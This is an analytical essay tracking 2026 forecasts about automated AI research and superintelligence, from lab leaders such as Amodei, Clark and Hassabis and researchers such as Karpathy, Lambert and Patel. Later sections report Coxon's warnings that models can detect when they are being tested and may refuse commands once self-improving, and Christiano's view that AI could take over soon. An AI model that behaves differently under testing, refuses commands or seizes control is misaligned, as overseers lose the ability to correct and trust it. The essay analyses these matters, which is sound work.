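Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row, mainly because the timetable needed much faster progress than past trends suggested. METR's time horizon was on course to reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he thought AI would do worse on a lab's own messy engineering than on METR's tasks. He also doubted that AI would speed up its own development enough to beat the trend. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster would make AI progress only about 70% faster. He thought powerful AI might take another one to four years even after AI had automated engineering.

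Progress in 2026 was faster than he expected. METR found that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so AI reached his year-end figure about eight months early. Greenblatt had suggested halving METR's figures to estimate performance on a lab's own tasks. That gives at least 8 hours, about the length of the day-long tasks in the March row.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April, Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He admitted he had clearly underestimated AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long. His own agents had done what looked like 3 to 12 months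 of useful work on large software projects.

The same agents did less well at research. When he gave them an AI R&D task that people had already optimised heavily, they made about a week's progress and were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them. In the September row, AI usually finishes tasks worth many months of work. That month, OpenAI reported that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. METR found that in October AI was still mostly helping people do research, which also fits badly with full automation of engineering in December.

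Anthropic's prediction therefore looks more likely than not to fail, although its deadline hasn't passed. But Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a similarly demanding milestone, would arrive before 2028. If it does, Anthropic will have been wrong by less than a year, which is much closer than anyone who expected it to take decades.

### What Anthropic's leaders have said since

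In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, and said it might be his most explicit yet. The report left out his caveat that it could take considerably longer. Because of that caveat, hardly any outcome could disprove what he wrote.

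In June, Anthropic published a timeline of its own work in which the stage where AI builds and trains models itself is dated "20XX?". The company neither repeated nor withdrew the early-2027 date there. Greenblatt had worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a mistake. By September, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026), Amodei expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, a prediction that nobody could score as right or wrong.

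Clark's forecast is much more precise, and hard to reconcile with the earlier prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. Greenblatt counted him among that prediction's supporters as of September 2025. In May 2026, Clark didn't expect automated AI R&D that year and gave it a 30% chance for 2027. Powerful AI, as Greenblatt reads it, includes automated AI R&D, so Clark's chance of powerful AI by early 2027 should be well below 30%. Clark may have moved his date later, or he may never have meant the prediction as strongly as Greenblatt took it. If his 30% covers everything up to the end of 2027, and the next 30% is spread evenly over 2028, his median for automated AI R&D is around the end of August 2028.

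Although Clark works at Anthropic, he based this prediction mainly on public papers, benchmarks and products. In one test he cites, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. The speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. He also cites PostTrainBench, in which AI agents fine-tune small open models. Models tuned by the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions tuned by the labs' own researchers.

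Clark concludes from such results that AI can automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering. He did not expect full automation in 2027 because he thinks research needs some transformative creativity, which AI had not yet shown. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

Clark and Greenblatt were much closer in spring 2026 than Anthropic and Greenblatt had been six months earlier. The probability Greenblatt attributed to Anthropic for the early-2027 prediction was about eight times his own, while Clark's probability of full automation by the end of 2028 was only about twice Greenblatt's. Their definitions aren't identical, but most of the narrowing is probably real, because Greenblatt said he had changed his mind and Clark's figure for 2027 was fairly modest.

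Anthropic might also delay the date on purpose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's promise that for 14 days after training each frontier model, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that a runaway loop would need six generations of models, and even then the delays would total only 12 weeks.

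### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's best-known prediction had a much earlier deadline. In March 2025 he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve.

He didn't specify whose code he meant. For the software industry as a whole, the prediction failed badly. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from surveys that AI wrote 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be far higher for the prediction to have been right.

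The more charitable reading is that Amodei's prediction was about Anthropic. In an October 2025 interview with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, he said it was "absolutely true" within the company. When Benioff checked that he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Journalists mostly reported the first answer. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged, and that the share would be closer to 90% if it included any useful code, such as single-use scripts.

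By May 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 80% of its merged code to Claude. It called this figure conservative, because its method misses some of Claude's code and because some of the remainder is generated automatically, not written by people. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experiments. Amodei's prediction was therefore nearly true of Anthropic eight months after its final deadline. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded a year on that Amodei was not exactly right, but that his main fault was oversimplifying. Its writer had set a reminder to check the prediction and had expected to laugh at it.

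Amodei's forecast was less than a year too early for his own company, a respectable error in this field. That he claimed too soon that it had come true is more worrying. Greenblatt now puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even on simple factual questions, but believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards because more people check them. Greenblatt also points out that people often misquote Amodei, who said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year.

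### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported two goals that OpenAI announced in October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. Altman warned that OpenAI might fail to meet them, and Pachocki said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Neither gave a probability, so Greenblatt couldn't tell how much the dates were predictions and how much they were ambitions.

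On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI's claim is plausible because its definition is undemanding. But the definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while the intervention rate OpenAI highlighted was for tasks of four to eight hours.

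The most quoted figure from the announcement is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so this means about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI was measuring time. An agent that spends all night on a bug and fails adds as much to the total as one that fixes it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes the figure as the amount of work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

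Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked, so the ratio of agent time to human time more than tripled in about two and a half months. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000, so a minority may account for much of the total. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. Agents did very little high-level planning, and the company expected research as a whole to speed up by less than these measures suggest.

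OpenAI says it's making "strong progress" towards the March 2028 goal. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that AI could keep improving at its recent pace until it reached recursive self-improvement. He gave no date beyond "the next few years". But he argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he expected and hoped that labs would voluntarily slow down. Such slowdowns could cause OpenAI to miss its target.

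However, a slowdown may delay research less than expected. After a security incident in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. When it restricted its Astra model further in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, and total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed barely changed.

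### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, usually gives dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, a narrower range than before, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* and gives the years as 2028 or possibly 2029.

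An AI with the full range of human abilities could do AI research, so Hassabis presumably expects automated research by about 2029 at the latest. AI may learn to do research before it can do everything else, so his date is compatible with OpenAI's target, even though it sounds later.

It's also compatible with his company's findings about its current models. Google DeepMind checks new models against its Critical Capability Levels, two of which cover automating and accelerating machine learning research. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, the company marked both as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch gives a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report that a model has reached such a level before the end of 2027. The forecast doesn't cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic, or results that Google DeepMind doesn't report, so the chance that some lab automates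 its research by then could be much higher.

### Where the claims stand

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025 | Forecast: AI writes 90% of code in "three to six months" | June to September 2025 | Missed; over 80% of merged code at Anthropic by May 2026 |
| Amodei | March 2025 | Possibility: AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Didn't happen |
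| Anthropic | March 2025 | Forecast: "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | End of June 2027, read generously | Open, but behind Greenblatt's timetable |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Target: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Target: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open; OpenAI reports "strong progress" |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Possibility: powerful AI in one to two years, or considerably later | None | Too hedged to fail |
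| Clark | May 2026 | Forecast: AI R&D without people, 30% for 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028 | End of 2027 and end of 2028 | Open |
| Pachocki | September 2026 | Expectation: progress "could be sustained" into recursive self-improvement | None; "next few years" | Open |
| Google DeepMind | By October 2026 | Finding: Gemini 4 Argon reached neither AI research threshold | None | Applies to that model only |
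| Hassabis | October 2026 | Forecast: AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Open |

Clark is the only one of these leaders who gave a probability, so only his forecast could be scored properly. The only target whose deadline has passed was also the most open to interpretation.

### Whether leaders speak for their staff

Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that Amodei and Clark were the only people he knew of at Anthropic who expected powerful AI as early as the company officially predicted, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. He still attributed the prediction to Anthropic because Amodei leads the company and Anthropic published it. That is reasonable for holding Anthropic to the prediction, but it would be a mistake to treat the prediction as the view of thousands of employees.

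When staff agree with their leaders, they may just be repeating them. At The Curve, an AI conference, an Anthropic employee said that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Greenblatt had talked to other employees and concluded that this was false. An outsider who heard both Amodei and the employee might have counted them as two insiders with direct knowledge, when one may have got the figure from the other.

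Unlike most of their staff, leaders also have reasons to give dates somewhat earlier than they expect. Bellan noted that OpenAI announced its goals on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. The timing doesn't show that anyone exaggerated, but investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate its own research. An early date also helps with recruitment, because an ambitious researcher who thinks the most important work will be over by 2028 has to join a lab now.

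The prospect of regulation could lead labs to give earlier or later dates. Anthropic made its boldest prediction while advising the government, and a near date makes policy advice seem urgent. Clark told Axios that the company wanted to explain recursive self-improvement to lawmakers before they heard about it elsewhere (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls Anthropic's warnings partly "a positioning play", since the company has built its brand on being the responsible lab. But a lab that frightens lawmakers too much may get rules it doesn't want, which is a reason to give later dates or none.

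Incentives differ again for findings about danger thresholds. A lab that reports crossing one may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a model, so it has a reason to conclude that the model falls just below the threshold. The same executives may therefore be tempted to overstate progress in an interview and understate it in a safety report. METR's complaint that Anthropic's public August report understated the company's acceleration fits this pattern, although Anthropic was franker in its prospectus, where misleading investors could get it sued.

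## Researchers with long timelines and how their views have moved

Most lab leaders who have given dates expect automated research or human-level AI before 2030. Some well-known researchers who have worked at frontier labs give much later dates, but usually for something other than automated AI research. Andrej Karpathy meant agents that could do an employee's job, Yann LeCun meant human-level AI, and Richard Ngo meant superintelligence. Someone could expect all of these to take a decade and still expect AI to do most of a lab's research within three years.

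Of these three, only LeCun worked at a frontier lab when he gave his date. In Field and colleagues' interviews, former lab staff were also less sure of the path to automated research than current staff were.

### Karpathy on what coding agents lacked

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla. In October 2025, when he worked at neither, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work. He meant an agent that you would hire like an employee or an intern, though Patel's transcript is headlined *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thought agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and couldn't remember what people told them. He based the estimate on intuition, after watching people make predictions about AI for about 15 years. He considered the remaining problems difficult but solvable,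 and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

His evidence about coding was more concrete. He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a simple ChatGPT. Agents helped him write routine code and rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well. He could use them for the rewrite because he had an older version that he understood and tests to catch mistakes.

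The agents did badly on the core of the project. When eight chips train a model together, they have to keep combining their results. Most people use a standard tool for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the agents kept trying to make him switch. They also added error checks he didn't need and called outdated functions. He concluded that agents were "not net useful" for this code.

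Patel pointed out that scenarios like *AI 2027* depend on AI being good at writing code that nobody has written before, which building better models requires. Karpathy agreed, and said his timelines were "a bit longer" because models were not very good at it.

Karpathy also criticised reinforcement learning, which labs use to train models on problems with checkable answers. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three of them reach the right answer. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. A person would review the solution to work out which parts had helped. If he is right, this method should be especially bad at teaching research, where a project involves many decisions and it is hard to tell from the outcome which were good.

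### Karpathy's move to Anthropic

Five months later, Karpathy gave a coding agent a small language model and left it alone for two days to change the training code and test the results. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The same changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. He called the method "autoresearch".

In October he had found agents more trouble than they were worth on code for training models, and this part of his case quickly went out of date. His broader argument held up better. The agent could test each change within minutes, and it made progress even though only about 3% of its experiments led to an improvement. An 11% saving is useful, but adjusting existing code until a number improves is very different from inventing a new way to train models.

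On May 19, 2026, Karpathy joined Anthropic's pre-training team. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would help launch a new team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. In his announcement, quoted by Quartz (2026), he said that the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he was excited to get back to R&D, but he gave no forecast.

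Karpathy's move to Anthropic is only weak evidence that he changed his timeline. Someone who thinks good agents are a decade away could still want to spend that decade building them, and Anthropic can offer colleagues and computing power that are hard to find elsewhere. In April, an observer might have thought there was a 30% chance that Karpathy had privately moved to a much shorter timeline. If a shorter timeline would make him twice as likely to take the job, the observer should now raise that estimate to about 46%. The autoresearch result is better evidence about how soon AI will automate research, whatever Karpathy now believes, because it shows what an agent did.

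### Sutskever and LeCun on what current models lack

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when he left and founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an age of research, after about five years in which labs made progress mainly by using more computing power and data. He thought models needed to learn more efficiently, as people do. He expected AI that learns like a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045.

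He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reports. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore doesn't refute him, and it's hard to tell what would, because he hasn't said exactly what is missing. He told Patel that he had ideas about it but couldn't discuss them freely. He also has a stake in whether scaling is enough, since his company, with $3 billion, would struggle against much richer labs if computing power were all that mattered. The early end of his range is only a year or two after the date Hassabis gives for AGI.

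LeCun objected to language models themselves. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said it would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI through his own research programme, according to a discussion in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. The programme, which he described in a 2022 paper, aims to build systems that learn how the world works and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions instead of predicting text. He has since left Meta to found a company that pursues this approach.

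One of LeCun's best-known arguments is that a language model's errors compound because it writes its answer one piece at a time. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model can never recover, it has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without an error. But models can recover. Patel said in the Karpathy interview that they seem most intelligent when they notice a mistake and back up, and by 2026 they could work on one hard problem for days. LeCun's date remains untested. He could be right about how long his own programme will take even if language models automate AI research first.

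### Ngo on fast progress without superintelligence

Ngo worked on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI in OpenAI's governance team, according to the podcast Manifold, and is now independent. By 2026 many people in AI safety were preparing for an intelligence explosion within a few years. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a comment in which Ngo predicted that they would prove "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". He doesn't expect superintelligence within eight years, even without a long pause in AI development, but he expects things to move so fast that it will feel as if the people with short timelines were right.

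Ngo's forecast conflicts with Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, but it is compatible with an automated AI researcher in 2028, as long as the remaining steps to superintelligence take another six years. He seems to take automated research seriously. In mid-2026, he worried that Resolution, an organisation that plans to automate alignment research, would make AI more capable, because automating alignment research is so similar to automating capabilities research. He published this after Resolution withdrew a job offer to him, though he says he had already written about the danger during the interviews.

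Ngo also expects very fast progress, so another year like 2026 wouldn't show whether he or the AI Futures Project is right. Only the arrival of superintelligence, or its failure to arrive when predicted, would show that.

### Why faster engineering may not supply new ideas

Karpathy, Sutskever and LeCun all thought that AI lacked something that more engineering alone might not provide. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the frontier labs, developed this argument further in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (autumn 2026). He writes that he is often surprised to hear top industry researchers predict that AI will be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He thinks they are reacting to how quickly AI is improving at engineering.

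Lambert expects that improvement to continue. Much of the code that trains and runs models has a clear measure of success, such as how much text each chip can process per second or how much an answer costs. Agents can therefore improve it by trial and error, and he expects them to be superhuman at engineering for large groups of chips in a few years. But he thinks this will only make experiments easier to run, not make the models "dramatically different in nature". He expects good ideas to become more valuable as they become easier to carry out.

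In his September essay, Lambert argues that the likely result is "lossy self-improvement", in which AI improves AI but much of the gain is lost in each round. He says the research that AI can automate is too narrow to greatly speed up overall progress while the cost of scaling grows exponentially. He adds that running more agents in parallel has diminishing returns, and that AI can do little about resource shortages or the politics of building large models.

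He accepts that AI may soon make designing and testing experiments ten times faster, but doesn't expect the same for forming hypotheses and building intuition. Much of science is also communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards. If experiments take half a researcher's time and become ten times faster, while nothing else changes, she gets only about 1.8 times as much done.

Lambert still finds it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pre-training research in two to three years, at least for choosing the data and architecture of the current kind of model. That means late 2028 or 2029, not much later than OpenAI's target of March 2028. He differs from the labs' most optimistic researchers mainly over what would happen next. He says foundational breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind, and allows that the labs may have seen alarming ones that aren't public.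 But he suspects the labs' culture explains more of the concern.

Other researchers disagree about ideas even when they agree about ordinary work. Lambert had GPT-6 Astra summarise the forecasts that three researchers gave on Patel's podcast. One of the researchers, John Schulman, co-founded OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic.

| Milestone | Charlie O'Neill | Beren Millidge | John Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
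| AI does a month of ordinary white-collar work | About 1 year, or 2 if it has to use a browser | About 3 years for all such work, sooner for 80–90% | About 1 year for an "okay" version |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | 5–10 years | Finds Schulman's date plausible | About 2 years |
| AI beats top experts at all computer-based work | 5–10 years | About 5 years in areas labs focus on, perhaps longer elsewhere | 3–4 years |

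O'Neill's date for office work is about as early as Schulman's, but his date for a tenfold gain in research is three to eight years later. He thinks researchers will still be slow to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said AI already made them about 12 times faster at their own work, so O'Neill presumably means something more demanding than those polls measured.

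### AI's mathematical results

AI's results in mathematics are the strongest evidence against the view that models can only repeat what people have already written. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Nobody had written these proofs before, so novelty alone doesn't stop current models, although Karpathy's experience with nanochat might have suggested that it does.

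People had already stated the mathematical problems that AI has solved. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find important new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks AI labs need these abilities less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a lab will use a training method that works even if nobody can explain it.

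Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that it could have been invented two years earlier, because many researchers already saw the value of attention, a technique that helps a model connect distant parts of a text. If he is right, an AI that patiently combined known ideas might have found it. But it's much easier to see which ideas belonged together after somebody has combined them, and a researcher in 2015 would have had many other plausible combinations to try.

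Patel, who has never worked at a frontier lab, changed his forecast in about three months. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, and thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. Alex Irpan, a researcher at Google, also moved his dates earlier, in blog posts in 2020 and 2024.

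AI's results in AI research are less impressive than its results in mathematics. In October, Owen and Bye's agents fell far short of a recent training method developed by people, and METR found that AI was still mostly helping people do research. The sceptics therefore still seem right that AI isn't supplying the important ideas in AI research. It's much less clear that this will last a decade, since AI went from struggling with high school maths competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years.

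### Whether AI research can be checked like mathematics

Cindy Wu, who criticised Patel's essay on X, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. A computer can check a proof, but a lab has to decide what a model should get better at before it can measure progress.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist. In pre-training, researchers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They could also test how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on pre-1700 material can work out general relativity. Patel adds that improvements often carry over between fields. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

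Wu also objected that someone has to create the data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The main improvements in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic data. Machine learning researchers could do both without being experts in other subjects, so Patel expects an AI able to do their job could too.

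This is a good answer for pre-training, but less convincing for later stages, where labs need tasks that teach a model to do useful work. Lambert says labs buy many of these tasks from outside companies, and that many researchers consider much of what they buy poor. He thinks this is clearly fixable, but the poor quality suggests that making good training tasks is harder than filtering text. Patel's more ambitious measures would also be hard to use, because a model might make no visible progress towards general relativity for years, which would give researchers little guidance about what to change.

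Patel still thinks that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job, which Karpathy had identified a year earlier as one of agents' main shortcomings. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI could automate AI research before models can learn on the job, and that this research would then produce the missing ability.

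### Replies to METR's November report

Many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR reported on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

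Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, not whether automated research would lead to superintelligence. Many people with long timelines doubt that it would, because they think AI will need data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's report gives them no reason to abandon that view, but they should still expect automated AI research sooner than before, unless they also reject METR's estimate of how much AI contributed.

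Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist outside the labs, doubts that automating individual tasks, even completely, would cause a sudden change. He was responding to Anthropic's data on its own research, which showed that Claude led over 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. He notes that the highest level of automation was still at 0%. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people do the essential but hard-to-specify work in between.

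He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it remains unclear how much their users have gained. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic would no longer need researchers if Claude led 100% of its research. But most software companies don't make the AI that writes their code. If Anthropic's research speeds up, its next model may be better at the work researchers still do, so the comparison may underestimate how quickly that work shrinks.

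Few of these replies came from people inside the labs. Williams counts Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. Williams is broadly sympathetic to them, but thinks the forecasting record seems to favour people who expected faster progress. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. But those forecasters weren't lab researchers, and the long forecasts from Karpathy, Sutskever, LeCun and Ngo all concern 2030 or later.

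## Safety staff, capabilities staff and the warnings of September 2026

The evidence only partly supports the common belief that safety staff have shorter timelines than the people who train models. Some of the earliest dates come from people whose careers have centred on AI risk, such as Kokotajlo and Christiano, and some of the latest come from people known for building models, such as LeCun and Karpathy. But the most widely read warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, who trained models, and the safety researchers who publicly supported him gave no date for automated AI research.

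### The warnings in order

Coxon resigned in the same week as three other events reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, September 3. Pachocki published his essay about slowing down on Sunday, and on Tuesday OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI (no connection to Anthropic's Jack Clark), wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) places his post a few hours before Coxon resigned, though people often cite it as part of the response to Coxon.

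Coxon announced on X on September 8 that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in the thread that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He was most specific about timing in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, republished by To Vima, where he said that AI was on track for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

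Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, posted a similar warning in a personal capacity. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

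### What they said about dates and what they said about danger

| Person | Work | On dates | On danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidan Clark | Research executive, OpenAI | Nothing | Unsure whether things are moving too fast |
| Coxon | Pre-training researcher, formerly at Anthropic and OpenAI | AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
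| Hubinger | Alignment lead, Anthropic | No date for automated research | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Marks | Oversight lead, Anthropic | No date for automated research | Extinction is possible, perhaps in the next few years |
| Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Nothing | Coxon is broadly right |

Coxon gave his date as a possibility, not a median. "Could" might mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, though "on track" suggests that he thinks it fairly likely. His date is for losing control, not for automating research. Since he fears that AI will start refusing commands once it improves itself, he presumably thinks AI could take over much of AI research before the end of 2027. That would put him close to Lifland and colleagues, who two months later came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that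 Coxon considers today's AI no threat to civilization, and that his colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

In his reply, Hubinger agreed that people at the labs believe AI could kill everyone, but he did not comment on Coxon's date of 2027. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate.

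Hubinger's figure also implies very little about when he expects automated research. Suppose one researcher sees a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and a 12% chance that it would then kill everyone. A second sees a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and a 45% chance that it would kill everyone. Both should put the risk at about 11%, although the first researcher's median date for superintelligence is before 2036 and the second's is after it. Hubinger's figure implies only that he gives AI powerful enough to kill everyone at least a 10% chance of arriving within a decade, and many people with long timelines would agree with that.

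Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's 10% is no higher than the second figure, but it is considerably more alarming because it is the chance within ten years, while the survey answers, as Nolan describes them, had no deadline.

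Coxon's reasons for leaving also had more to do with control than with speed, and a researcher who expected automated research in 2035 could have resigned for much the same reasons. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models were getting harder to monitor and could now detect when someone was testing them, and that competition would push companies to cut corners. He hadn't seen Anthropic do so, and he told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" of his two employers.

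### Two explanations for a gap between roles

If safety staff do expect automated research earlier than capabilities staff, it may be because people who expect it soon choose safety work. Someone who thinks AI will automate its own development by 2028 has an obvious reason to work on safety now, while someone who expects it in 2045 may feel free to do something else first. If this explains the gap, safety staff should give earlier dates than capabilities staff when they are hired, and the gap should persist after both groups have spent years looking at the same results.

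But expecting an early date can also attract people to capabilities work. The "deep believers" who leave universities for the labs may join either kind of team, so this belief could influence whether people work at a lab or a university without much influencing which team they join within a lab.

Alternatively, the people who train models may see more of the evidence. They know how a training run is going before anyone else, and which promising ideas failed. They might then give later dates than safety staff if they mostly see failures, or earlier dates if each run does better than they expected. Either way, new staff in the two roles should start with similar dates that later diverge. The gap should narrow whenever the results reach everyone in the company.

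Differences in access may be fairly small at Anthropic. Coxon said employees discuss the models' abilities in a Slack channel, and most staff can use at least some models before release. But a safety researcher can't tell from using a finished model how many ideas the pre-training team tried, or how much human judgment the work needed.

The public record shows that a person's job doesn't determine their forecast. Coxon, who worked on pre-training, gave one of the earliest dates. Schulman's forecast of a tenfold productivity gain in about two years and OpenAI's March 2028 target also come from people who build models. Ngo, who worked on governance, doesn't expect superintelligence within eight years. These forecasts concern different milestones, so nobody can rank them precisely.

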